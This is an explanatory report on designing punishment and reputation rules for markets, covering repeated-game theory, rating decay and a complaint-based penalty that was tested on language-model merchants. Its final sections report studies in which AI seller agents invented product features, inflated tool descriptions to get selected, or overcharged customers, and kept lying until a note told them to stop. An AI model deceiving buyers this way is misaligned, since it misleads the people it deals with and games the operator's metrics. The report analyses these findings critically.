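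The operator can improve the signal by moving the trigger. Suppose it reacts only to much worse signals, which an honest player produces 2% of the time and a cheat 32% of the time. The punishment now has to last five periods, but *V* rises from 8.0 to 9.3. The stricter trigger misses most cheating but removes four-fifths of the false alarms. The rule about the shortest punishment therefore applies only once the trigger is fixed. Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), similarly argues that cartels generally lose efficiency by punishing over a wider range of prices, but less severely, because the wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. A deadband, which exempts bad signals near the level that honest agents produce by chance, also makes the trigger stricter. Rare, heavy penalties still have the drawbacks described earlier.

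A group can make cheating less tempting by asking for less cooperation. Green and Porter note that a cartel choosing its trigger and punishment length to maximise profit would restrict output less than a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. In the simplified game, if a looser agreement lowered *r* to 0.95 and *g* to 0.45, one period of punishment would be enough and *V* would be 8.7.

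### Forgiveness between two players

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other by refusing to cooperate. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won those tournaments.

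Tit-for-tat does badly once players make mistakes. A single accidental defection starts a run of alternating retaliation, and a second accident can turn that into constant mutual defection. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically reduce performance. If accidents are equally likely in both directions, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in all four combinations of moves. They average 2.25 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. This average holds however rare the accidents are, because when accidents are rarer, each run of retaliation also lasts longer before another accident ends it.

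Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability *f*. Let *B* be the payoff for betraying a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The most forgiveness a player can safely offer is then

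*f* = the smaller of (2*R* − *S* − *B*) / (*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

The first limit on *f* makes a single defection unprofitable. A player who defects once gains *B* − *R*, which is 2 in Axelrod's game. In the next round it loses *R* − *S*, or 3, if the other player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *f*. A single defection therefore brings no net gain as long as *f* is at most 1/3. The second limit makes constant defection unprofitable, and here it is 1/2. As with the length of a punishment, the aim is to be as lenient as deterrence allows, so a player should use the smaller limit and forgive one defection in three. When one of two such players defects by accident, two retaliatory defections follow on average before cooperation resumes.

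Nowak and Sigmund found nearly the same value in a 1992 computer experiment. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) describes the experiment and partly explains its result. The experiment started with 99 randomly chosen strategies, each defined by its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected, plus one that was almost tit-for-tat. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common over time. At first, the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to eliminate the rest. The near-tit-for-tat strategy then took over, and much later a strategy close to generous tit-for-tat, with *f* near 1/3, replaced it.

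That was one sample of strategies with one set of payoffs. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a more general result for populations with only constant defectors, near-tit-for-tat players and generous players. The generous players can eliminate both other groups if their forgiveness does not exceed a certain level, although whether they do depends on the starting mix. With Axelrod's payoffs and somewhat more forgiveness, the constant defectors can still die out, but near-tit-for-tat players survive alongside the generous ones.

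Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament with noise in which generosity also did well and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. But the right amount of generosity is harder to find when a player has several partners and a bad experience with one affects how it treats another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* compares groups of generous players that each face one constant defector. As this spillover increases, the level of generosity that gives the generous players the largest advantage over the defector first rises and then falls. The highest level of generosity that can withstand the defector falls as spillover increases or as players have more neighbours.

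### Exclusion in a large population

In a large market two agents may meet only once, so punishment has to come from later partners who can see an agent's record. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, study a rule that excludes a player after *K* recorded defections. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than *K* recorded defections, and otherwise both defect. Exclusion is permanent, unlike in a system where reputation scores fade. Records are noisy, so a player that cooperates is sometimes recorded as defecting.

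Allowing a second mark before exclusion can greatly increase the share of players in good standing. In one example, players stay for five periods on average, and a cooperative move has a 2% chance of being recorded as a defection. If everyone follows the rule and one mark is enough for exclusion, only about 25% of players are in good standing in the long run. Recording errors alone would leave about 93% in good standing. The rest of the loss comes from contagion, because a player that meets an excluded partner is supposed to defect and gets a mark for doing so. With *K* = 2, a population that starts with clean records settles at about 99% in good standing, but one that starts with everyone excluded recovers only to about 65%, as new players replace old ones. An operator that relaxes a strict rule may therefore benefit much less if it keeps the old records.

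But a high *K* lets a player with a clean record cheat several times before it risks exclusion. Clark and colleagues derive limits on what any choice of *K* can achieve. In their model, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the cooperator gets −*l*.

Newcomers first have to prefer cooperating with a good partner to cheating them. A newcomer's loss from a first mark is at most the share of the population in good standing, so *g* has to be smaller than that share.

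The other limit comes from players who are one mark away from exclusion. When such a player meets an excluded partner, the rule requires it to defect, which will get it excluded too. If it cooperates instead, it loses *l* but probably keeps its good standing. When players live long and recording errors are rare, good standing is worth about *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of players in good standing. This is the number of good partners the player can expect to meet before the next bad one. The player follows the rule only if *l* is larger than this value, which means *m* must be below *l*/(1 + *l*).

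The two conditions can both hold only if *g* is less than *l*/(1 + *l*), which is also the maximum share of players in good standing. With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 2.5, that maximum is about 71%, and both players cooperate in about half of all meetings. Within these limits, a carefully chosen *K* does as well as any other rule under which bad standing is permanent and two players cooperate only if both are in good standing. If *g* is above *l*/(1 + *l*), none of these rules can sustain cooperation when lives are long and errors are rare.

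The difficulty is that the record counts only what a player did, so refusing to cooperate with a known cheat leaves the same mark as cheating an honest partner. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that also recording how each partner behaved is enough to solve this. The system can then excuse justified defections, and cooperation becomes possible for any *g* and *l* in the paper's prisoner's dilemma if players live long and errors are rare. Players in bad standing can also regain good standing. The paper cites eBay as a platform where users cannot see how a trader's past partners behaved, and Airbnb as one where they can look up feedback on those partners.

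Without that context, a different rule can sometimes help, under which players close to exclusion cooperate with everyone, including defectors, so that not too many fall into bad standing. But all of this requires records that last. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found that when players can erase their records, no rule that every player strictly prefers to follow can sustain cooperation.

### Patience and knowledge of the rules

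Punishment deters cheating in these models only if players care enough about the future. In the punishment example, even permanent punishment would be too weak to deter cheating if the discount factor were below two-thirds. An agent whose owner plans to shut it down next week may have a discount factor well below that, regardless of the operator's rules.

The players also need to know a good deal. Green and Porter's firms know one another's costs and correctly predict what the others will do. In Clark and colleagues' 2020 model, everyone follows the same strategy and agrees on what each record contains. Even then, universal defection is also an equilibrium, so a good choice of *K* makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Nowak and Sigmund's strategies need no foresight, but their result depends on successful strategies spreading over a long time.

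Language-model agents may not work out how much noise to allow for, even when they have the information to do so. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and started cooperating again after a defection when researchers told it in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Newer models may do this without being told, but an operator can easily test whether telling agents about the error rate makes them more forgiving.

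## How much of the past a reputation should keep

Under Clark and colleagues' exclusion rule, a recorded defection counts against a player forever. Online marketplaces often show buyers a shorter record. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, notes that the Chinese marketplace TMall prominently displays the number of positive and negative reviews each shop received in the last two weeks, while eBay covers the last few months. An operator who scores agents also has to choose how much of the past to count, using either a fixed-length window or a retention factor λ.

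A score that counts only recent jobs reacts quickly when a seller turns bad, but it rests on so few jobs that luck moves it a lot. The length of the record also changes how sellers behave, and economic models give conflicting results on whether dropping older jobs makes sellers more or less honest.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that needs only two numbers for each seller, a count *r* of good outcomes and a count *s* of bad ones:

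score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A newcomer scores 0.5, and a seller with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. The score is a posterior mean, the estimated chance that the next job will go well. It assumes that the observer started out thinking every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, then updated on the record using Bayes' rule. The beta distribution describes the observer's belief at each stage. The extra 1 and 2 in the formula come from the starting belief and affect the score a lot after three jobs but hardly at all after 300.

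A buyer who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to each count, and the operator can give large transactions more weight than small ones. The weighting makes it harder to build a record on trivial sales and then use it to commit a large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail cite three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand.

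The basic formula gives a job from three years ago as much weight as yesterday's. As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, this amounts to assuming that a seller's chance of success never changes. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by λ before adding each new rating:

*r* ← λ × *r* + new good rating

*s* ← λ × *s* + new bad rating

They call λ the forgetting factor, although a higher value means less forgetting. If each rating has a weight of 1, the two counts together cannot exceed 10 at λ = 0.9, or 100 at λ = 0.99. The starting belief does not fade, so a low λ caps the score. At λ = 0.9, a flawless seller never scores above 0.917, and a seller whose work is good 95% of the time averages 0.875.

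### Speed against noise

Leaving out the starting belief gives a simpler, exponentially weighted score:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

The result is 1 for a good job and 0 for a bad one. Suppose an honest seller does good work 95% of the time, and the operator sets an alarm at 0.85. The seller's score averages 0.95, with a standard deviation of

√[0.95 × 0.05 × (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)]

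If the seller starts cheating on every job, its expected score after *n* jobs is 0.95 × λⁿ.

| λ | Jobs before a constant cheat's expected score crosses the alarm | Standard deviation of an honest seller's score | Standard deviations between the honest average and the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.035 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0.015 | 6.5 |

The seller's score changes with every job, so an honest seller has many chances to cross a threshold set at two standard deviations. At λ = 0.9, a second bad job within six jobs of the first sets off the alarm, and an honest seller has a false alarm about once every 60 jobs. At λ = 0.99, false alarms are very rare, but a cheat gets through 12 jobs before the alarm goes off. In the spreadsheet market from the first section, where cheating brings in an extra 6 credits a job, the cheat gains 72 credits, compared with 12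 at λ = 0.9. The middle setting looks best here, since it catches the cheat only one job later than λ = 0.9 and gives honest sellers considerably more room for occasional bad jobs.

A longer memory is better at catching a small decline. If a seller slips from 95% good work to 90%, its average score falls by 0.05. At λ = 0.9 that is one standard deviation of the score, which is hard to tell from bad luck. At λ = 0.99 it is more than three, but the score takes about 70 jobs to fall halfway to its new average. An operator could keep both scores, using the faster one (λ = 0.9) to catch blatant cheating and the slower one to catch small declines.

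The alarm threshold also has to suit the formula. With Jøsang and Ismail's version at λ = 0.9, the same honest seller averages 0.875 and would spend roughly a quarter of its time below 0.85. Storj Labs (2022), a company that stores customers' files on other people's computers, rates those machines using a beta score with a forgetting factor. Its code shrinks the starting belief along with everything else, so a machine with a long record ends up with the simple weighted average, and a threshold of 0.85 would be further below its average score.

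### The case for forgetting

If old ratings never lose weight, a seller with a long good record can cheat many times before its score falls much. A seller with 95 good ratings and 5 bad ones falls below a beta score of 0.85 only after cheating on 11 jobs in a row. With 950 good ratings and 50 bad ones, it takes 117 jobs.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, found a similar problem when buyers draw the best possible conclusions from the record. In their model, one long-lived player, here a seller, deals with a new buyer each round. The seller is either committed to always working honestly or self-interested. Buyers see a noisy signal from every earlier round, but not what the seller did.

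In the paper's example, the seller earns 2 from serving a trusting buyer honestly and 3 from cheating one. If the buyer doesn't trust the seller, the seller earns 0 from honest work and 1 from cheating. A buyer does best to trust the seller if the seller is more likely than not to be honest. Earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine showed that a patient self-interested seller can expect to average nearly 2 or more, because buyers may take it for the committed type.

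That advantage does not last. Buyers who have seen a long good record attribute the next bad signal to noise, so a single act of cheating barely harms the seller. The seller therefore cheats from time to time, and the bad signals build up until buyers are almost certain that it is self-interested. Cripps and colleagues proved that this eventually happens in every equilibrium, however patient the seller is.

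Trade can continue at that point, because buyers can still respond to bad signals by withdrawing their trust for a while. If honest work produces a good signal 95% of the time and cheating does so 30% of the time, a patient seller can earn up to 1.92 a round. The missing 0.08 is lost to false positives, according to the same formula as in the previous section. With less accurate signals, at 80% and 40%, the maximum is 1.5. But in another equilibrium, the seller always cheats, nobody trusts it, and it earns 1. Once buyers know the seller's type, the possibility that it is committed no longer rules this equilibrium out.

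The result depends on noisy signals, a seller whose type never changes, and buyers who see the whole history. If buyers could see each action perfectly, one act of cheating would expose the seller, and a reputation could last forever. It could also last if the seller's type sometimes changed, for instance when the business got a new owner, because buyers could then never be sure of the seller's current type.

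Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, studied a market in which a central operator observes every signal but shows buyers only a rating from a finite set, such as one to five stars. Buyers therefore never see enough evidence to settle whether the seller is committed. Ekmekci proved that if there is some chance the seller is committed, a suitable rating system has an equilibrium in which the seller can always expect nearly the payoff it would get by publicly binding itself to its best course of conduct. This holds after every history, so a long good record no longer lets the seller cheat with almost no loss.

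The proof shows that such a system exists, but an operator would still have to find one, and the players would have to settle on the right equilibrium. Ekmekci also constructed rating systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so the best system depends on whose payoff the operator cares about.

Permanent records can also distort the choices of honest experts. Ely and Välimäki (2003) showed that an expert may choose one action too often because it looks good on the record. A mechanic might avoid recommending an expensive repair that a car needs, for fear of looking like a cheat. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* finds that a finite memory can do better in such markets than a full record or none.

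A more mundane reason to forget old ratings is that the meaning of a score changes over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen sharply, and attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to raters applying lower standards. Averaging a seller's whole history then puts established sellers at a disadvantage, because some of their ratings date from when raters were stricter.

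### Building a reputation in order to spend it

A short record creates the opposite problem, because a seller can wait for its offences to disappear and then commit more. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market in which each buyer sees only the seller's last few actions. A recent bad action tells buyers that the seller is self-interested. They still trust it a little more each round, because they know it has a reason to behave while it clears its record. Once the bad action drops out of view, a new buyer cannot tell the seller from one committed to behaving well, and the seller can cheat again.

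Liu and Skrzypacz call the build-up a reputation bubble. Buyers who know what the seller is like benefit from its temporary good behaviour, at the expense of later buyers who don't know. A seller may also pay to rebuild its record faster. *Harvesting Ratings* models firms that temporarily cut their prices to attract favourable ratings and then profit from the inflated reputation.

Pei shows that these cycles depend on two assumptions. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, buyers see the order of the seller's recent actions, and honest work costs a trusted seller more than a distrusted one. In Pei's model, buyers see only how many good and bad actions the seller took in the last *K* rounds, and honest work costs a trusted seller less. His example is a maker of customised goods. A distrustful buyer returns part of the order, and returned customised goods resell for less than standard ones, so customising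 costs the seller more when the buyer is distrustful.

Under these assumptions, a seller never gains by exploiting a clean record and later restoring it. If it was willing to work honestly while buyers distrusted it, it has even more reason to do so once they trust it. A patient seller can secure nearly the full payoff from an honest reputation even if buyers see only its last action.

For buyers, though, a longer record can be worse. Suppose they trust any seller that is at least 80% likely to be honest. If the record covers five rounds, a seller can cheat in every fifth one. Buyers who see one bad action in the last five rounds put the chance of being cheated at about 20%, which is just low enough for them to trust the seller, so the seller has no reason to stop cheating. If the record covers four rounds, one bad action implies a 25% chance of being cheated, and buyers refuse to trust the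 seller.

In general, if buyers need the seller to be honest with probability at least *x*, the record has to be shorter than 1/(1 − *x*) rounds, rounded up. A patient seller is then honest in almost every round in every equilibrium. With a longer record, more buyers see each offence, but each of them has less reason to act on it.

Both of Pei's changes matter. If buyers see the order of actions and the record is long enough, some equilibria give both sides low payoffs. If honest work costs more when buyers are trusting, using up a reputation and rebuilding it can again be the seller's best plan. The second case is probably more common for ordinary services, because a trusted seller gets larger orders and has more to gain by cheating on them. In that case, publishing counts instead of a dated list will not by itself stop the cycles.

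Hiding detail can also keep individual ratings anonymous. eBay showed its detailed seller ratings only as moving averages, so a seller could not identify an individual buyer's rating (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016).

None of these models gives a value for λ. Liu and Skrzypacz's and Pei's results concern windows that drop an action completely after *K* rounds, whereas an exponential score only reduces its weight. The amount of noise in the signals is a better guide to choosing λ. If signals are very accurate and sellers rarely change, a long record loses less of its deterrent effect, and a short one mainly gives cheats a fresh start. If signals are noisy and the record keeps everything, each new offence eventually does barely any harm to a seller's reputation.

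### Which marks should fade

An operator can let the whole score fade toward zero, shrink the counts of good and bad marks so that the score returns to a neutral starting value, or forget only the good marks or only the bad ones. The table shows beta scores for two sellers who stop trading for 22 periods. At λ = 0.9, whatever is fading shrinks by about nine-tenths in that time. A newcomer would score 0.50.

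| What fades | Good seller (9 good, 1 bad) | Bad seller (1 good, 9 bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| The whole score, toward zero | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Both counts, toward 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Bad marks only | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Good marks only | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Decay toward zero favours newcomers and sellers who trade constantly. A good seller that takes a break returns with a far worse score than one that has never done a job. SWARM uses this kind of decay, multiplying scores by λ. Its runs went slightly better without decay, but the agents in them could not respond to decay. If a system's scores run from −1 to +1, zero is neutral, and the effect is closer to the third row.

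Letting reputations decay toward a neutral value benefits offenders who are willing to wait. The good seller's lead over the bad one shrinks from 0.67 to 0.26.

Forgetting only bad marks helps offenders most, because a bad seller ends up slightly ahead of a newcomer. It also helps honest sellers who received bad marks by mistake.

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) recommends keeping bad marks longer than good ones in a market where the average seller isn't worth buying from. This seems perverse, because forgetting only the good marks makes a proven seller look like a newcomer. In the paper's model, sellers switch between good and bad quality at random, and buyers learn the quality only after paying.

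Suppose a product costs 1 to supply and is worth 1.5 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If 60% of sellers are good, a buyer who knows nothing about a seller will pay at most 0.9, which does not cover the cost. After a bad mark, the chance that the seller is now good rises over time, but never above 60%. If the mark is permanent, the seller can never sell again, even after its quality recovers, because it cannot earn a new rating without a sale. Every good seller eventually turns bad and gets a bad mark, so trade eventually stops.

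The operator can keep this market going by deleting old marks selectively. Keeping bad marks for a long time prevents recently bad sellers from joining the group with no marks, while deleting good marks quickly returns proven sellers to it. This raises the group's average quality until buyers are willing to try someone from it, which produces new ratings. When the average seller is good enough to buy from without any information, a wide range of deletion policies works.

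Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo contrast this with the advice of Elul and Gottardi (2015), who favour forgetting borrowers' defaults and keeping their repayments on record forever. Elul and Gottardi model how records affect borrowers' effort, whereas sellers in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model cannot affect their own quality, so records can only steer buyers toward better sellers and have no deterrent effect. In an extension where effort does affect quality, the same policies still work, though possibly in a narrower range of conditions.

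The operator also has to choose what makes a mark fade. In SWARM, scores shrink every period, so an offender can recover by waiting. Jøsang and Ismail, like Storj Labs, shrink the counts only when a new rating arrives, so an offender has to find customers before its record can improve. But Jøsang and Ismail's formula leaves a loophole if the operator gives small transactions less weight. Each new rating multiplies the old counts by the same λ, even if it adds almost nothing, so at λ = 0.9 a seller could remove nine-tenths of a bad record with 22 trivial sales. To close the loophole, the operator can make the old counts shrink less when the new rating has little weight.

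Jøsang and Ismail assume that no agent can change its identity. If agents could, the bad seller in the table could raise its reputation from 0.17 to 0.50 at once by registering under a new name, whatever the value of λ.

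## A marketplace penalty based on noisy complaints

Jøsang and Ismail's reputation score relies on each rating being a fair account of how a job went. Many platforms have only complaints, which are less reliable because some buyers complain by mistake and many misled buyers never notice or don't report it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP) for this situation and tested it on language models acting as merchants. In their simulations, honest sellers lost no sales because of the penalty, but merchants hardly changed what they wrote until they received a separate note with instructions to undo whatever had hurt them.

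### Merchants that invent product features

Each merchant is a language model that writes the listing for one product. It receives some of the product's true attributes and its rivals' current listings, and it can add other claims. The products come from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, so Yang and colleagues could check every added claim against the full record. The fabrication rate is the share of added claims that the record does not support, so a correct guess does not count as fabrication.

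The experiments used four models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have downloadable weights, and the closed models GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the same models acted as shoppers and chose between an honest listing and one padded with invented features, the two closed models picked the padded one at least 95% of the time.

Asking merchants to be honest did little when they were also under pressure to compete, and fabrication rates were still 63–80%. However, the competitive pressure conflicted with the honesty instruction. One version told merchants that their only objective was to beat competitors, and another told them to "ignore generic disclaimers", so the result partly reflects which instruction the models followed.

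Some newer models fabricate less. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had seller agents repeatedly rewrite the descriptions of real data tools, instructed only to get selected more often. All five models added claims. With four of them, the final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that contradicted the sample output the seller had seen. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 for Amazon tools. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returns made that model's exaggeration mild too. The fabrication rates in the CARP study therefore don't reliably predict how much a current model will lie, and an operator would have to measure that for the models on its own platform.

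### Why a flat penalty fails

In each round, the platform sees a complaint rate *D* for each seller:

*D* = *p*_det(*r*) × *H* + *p*_false × (1 − *H*) + sampling noise

*H* is the harm, roughly the share of buyers that the seller misled. It equals the fabrication rate multiplied by an exposure factor, which rises with the seller's reputation *r* because trusted sellers reach more buyers. A misled buyer complains with probability *p*_det(*r*), which falls as *r* rises. A satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability *p*_false. The platform never observes *H* or the fabrication rate.

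Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and merchants see it as a rating out of five stars. After each round it becomes

*r* + *a* × (1 − *r*) − *P*

cut off at 0 and 1. The recovery rate *a* is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a seller regains each round, and *P* is the penalty. (Yang and colleagues write ρ for the recovery rate.)

The obvious penalty is a flat one, *P* = *c* × *D*, where *c* sets the severity. An honest seller still gets complaints at the rate *p*_false. Its reputation settles where recovery balances the penalty, so *a* × (1 − *r*) = *c* × *p*_false, which gives

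*r* = 1 − *c* × *p*_false / *a*

The paper's figures imply a *p*_false of 5%. If *a* were 0.3, an honest seller would settle at 0.83 with *c* = 1 and at 0.50 with *c* = 3. Raising *c* increases the penalties on liars and honest sellers by the same proportion.

A flat penalty would also punish trusted sellers the least for each lie, even though they reach the most buyers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise these sellers less, so a misled buyer is about 4.6 times less likely to complain about a seller with a perfect reputation than about one with a reputation of zero.

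CARP changes the penalty to

*P* = *c* × (1 + *s* × *r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Sellers whose complaint rate is below the deadband τ receive no penalty. The slope *s* (λ in the paper) makes the penalty more severe for sellers with higher reputations.

### Setting the deadband

The platform can estimate the deadband from complaint rates it already has. If honest sellers are the largest group, their complaint rates cluster around *p*_false, while the liars' rates are higher. A low quantile of all sellers' rates therefore approximates *p*_false. The platform adds a margin *m* on top:

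τ = (1 + *m*) × *p*_false

With *p*_false at 5% and a margin of one half, the deadband is 7.5%, the value in the simulations.

This estimate fails if most sellers lie, because even a low quantile of complaint rates may then come from a liar. Yang and colleagues suggest using a lower quantile in such markets, but the merchants in their paper fabricated most of the claims they added when nothing stopped them. A platform full of such merchants would need to learn the honest complaint rate another way, for instance from sellers whose products it has checked itself.

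The margin also has to cover chance variation in complaints, which matters most for small sellers. An honest seller with 20 orders exceeds a 7.5% deadband if two buyers complain by mistake, which happens in about a quarter of rounds. An honest seller with 1,000 orders almost never exceeds it. eBay's *global seller performance policy* allows defects in up to 2% of transactions and rates sellers who exceed that limit as below standard only if the defects involve more than four different buyers. A seller with three defects in 100 sales would therefore not be rated below standard.

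Amazon instead removes some doubtful complaints before counting. According to Amazon's *Order defect rate*, a seller must keep its rate of defective orders under 1% over 60 days. The count excludes negative feedback that the buyer withdrew, chargebacks for stolen cards, and claims that Amazon reverses on appeal because the seller was not at fault. This lowers *p*_false, so the platform can use a tighter limit, but someone has to review the cases.

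### Setting the slope

The slope is meant to make a lie equally costly at every reputation. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule of dividing the harm by the chance of detection, the severity should be proportional to 1/*p*_det(*r*). Matching CARP's straight-line formula to this at the two ends of the reputation scale gives

*s* = *p*_det(0) / *p*_det(1) − 1

With detection 4.6 times lower at the top, *s* is 3.6.

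The platform cannot measure this ratio from complaints, because it does not know which buyers a seller misled, so Yang and colleagues assume it. A grid search in their simulator picked about the same slope and deadband, but detection in the simulator falls with reputation in the way they assumed. The search confirms that the settings suit the model, but it does not test whether the model describes real buyers. The operator chooses the remaining numbers, *m*, *c* and *a*.

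Some evidence suggests that the assumption has the right direction. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) examined eBay sellers who had received a negative rating that the buyer later confirmed was a mistake. Until the seller got it removed, later buyers saw a worse record even though the service had not changed. Among the busier new sellers, the share of subsequent ratings that were negative rose from about 3.0% to 4.5%. Buyers seem more willing to criticise a seller whose record already looks worse. But one bad rating is a much smaller change than a fall from a perfect reputation to zero, so these figures cannot confirm or rule out a 4.6-fold difference.

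Even if the assumption is right, the slope does not fully make up for the missing complaints. The table below uses the paper's deadband and slope, and an assumed 90% complaint rate among misled buyers when the seller's reputation is zero. That rate roughly fits the paper's other results. The penalties are in multiples of *c*.

| Buyers misled | Complaint rate, reputation 0 | Complaint rate, reputation 1 | Penalty, reputation 0 | Penalty, reputation 1 |
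|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.5% | 0.060 | 0 |
| 20% | 22.0% | 7.9% | 0.145 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 12.3% | 0.400 | 0.220 |
| 100% | 90.0% | 19.6% | 0.825 | 0.555 |

The slope works fairly well for a seller that misleads every buyer. The top-rated seller's penalty is two-thirds of the bottom-rated seller's, compared with about a fifth under a flat rule. But a top-rated seller that misleads 20% of its buyers loses only about an eighth as much as a bottom-rated seller that misleads the same share, and at 10% it loses nothing. This is because the slope multiplies only the complaints above the deadband, and a trusted seller has few of those. An operator could narrow the deadband for trusted sellers with many orders, since chance affects their complaint rates less.

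It is also unclear how much the slope adds. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that dividing by the chance of detection is almost never necessary for optimal deterrence and that smaller penalties can often achieve it. Once a deadband protects honest sellers, a platform could simply raise *c* for everyone until lying is no longer profitable. Yang and colleagues did not test a deadband with constant severity, though they did test CARP without the deadband.

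### Comparison with other reputation rules

Yang and colleagues ran the main comparison with 30 competing merchants over five rounds, and repeated it for each of the four models with 30 random draws of the market. The alternatives were a flat penalty with *c* = 3, a moving average of recent complaints, the Beta score, and CUSUM, which adds up complaints above a small allowance and penalises a merchant when the total crosses a threshold.

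| Rule | Honest seller's sales, as a share of full volume |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Moving average | 96% |
| Beta score | 96% |
| CUSUM | 96% |
| Flat penalty, *c* = 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the deadband | 89% |

CARP's 100% follows almost directly from its design, because honest sellers average a 5% complaint rate and the penalty starts at 7.5%. Without the deadband, honest sellers did worse than under the flat penalty, probably because the slope penalizes high-reputation sellers most and honest sellers usually have high reputations.

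Yang and colleagues measure welfare by adding the share of buyers who relied on a false claim to the share of sales that an honest seller lost, then negating the sum. CARP scored best on all four models. The measure leaves out the dishonest merchants' profits and gives the two kinds of loss equal weight, so an operator who cared mostly about misled buyers might rank the rules differently.

Every rule in this comparison was tested on merchants that also had SPARC, the component that sends the note. This makes the comparison fair, but the results do not show how well any of the rules would work with ordinary merchants.

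### The note that changed what merchants wrote

Under SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), the program adds a few lines to a merchant's prompt after a round in which its reputation fell. The lines state that the merchant's reputation and sales have fallen and that whatever it changed in its last listing is hurting it, and tell it to reverse that change. A second version stays in the prompt for the rest of the run and tells the merchant not to reintroduce the change, even after its score recovers.

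Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants over six rounds under four conditions to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the note. One group had no penalty and no note. Two groups received a neutral note about the organisation and wording of their listings, one without a penalty and one under CARP. The last group had CARP and SPARC. The neutral notes were as long as SPARC's and arrived in the same rounds.

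The neutral note had almost no effect on fabrication, either alone or with CARP. Under CARP, merchants lost reputation and sales but kept inventing features at about the same rate. Compared with the neutral note and no penalty, CARP combined with the lasting version of SPARC lowered fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. The short-lived version worked less well. Merchants stopped lying while their scores were falling, then started again once the scores recovered.

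Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because merchants lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. But besides reminding a merchant of its losses, the note attributes them to the merchant's latest change and includes an instruction to undo it. They also report that when they showed the note in every round, merchants became honest even if their reputation had never fallen. This suggests that the models were largely following the note's instruction. A clearer test would give SPARC's note, at the same times, to merchants that had suffered no loss.

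The merchants' stated reasons do not settle the matter. Under CARP and SPARC, 62–80% of their explanations blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim they had added, but the note had already suggested this diagnosis. In another condition, merchants read in every round's prompt that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Many then gave the same kind of explanation without acting on it, and their fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% under SPARC.

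Reputation also did little to improve a newer model's behaviour in a different kind of market. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents sold services, such as repairs, to customers who could not judge what they needed. Each market had four sellers and four customers and ran for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. In some conditions, customers could recognise a seller who had treated them before. This often slightly reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on welfare. Instructions to care about fairness or total welfare nearly eliminated outright fraud. These reputations were private to each customer, so sellers had less to lose than under a public rating.

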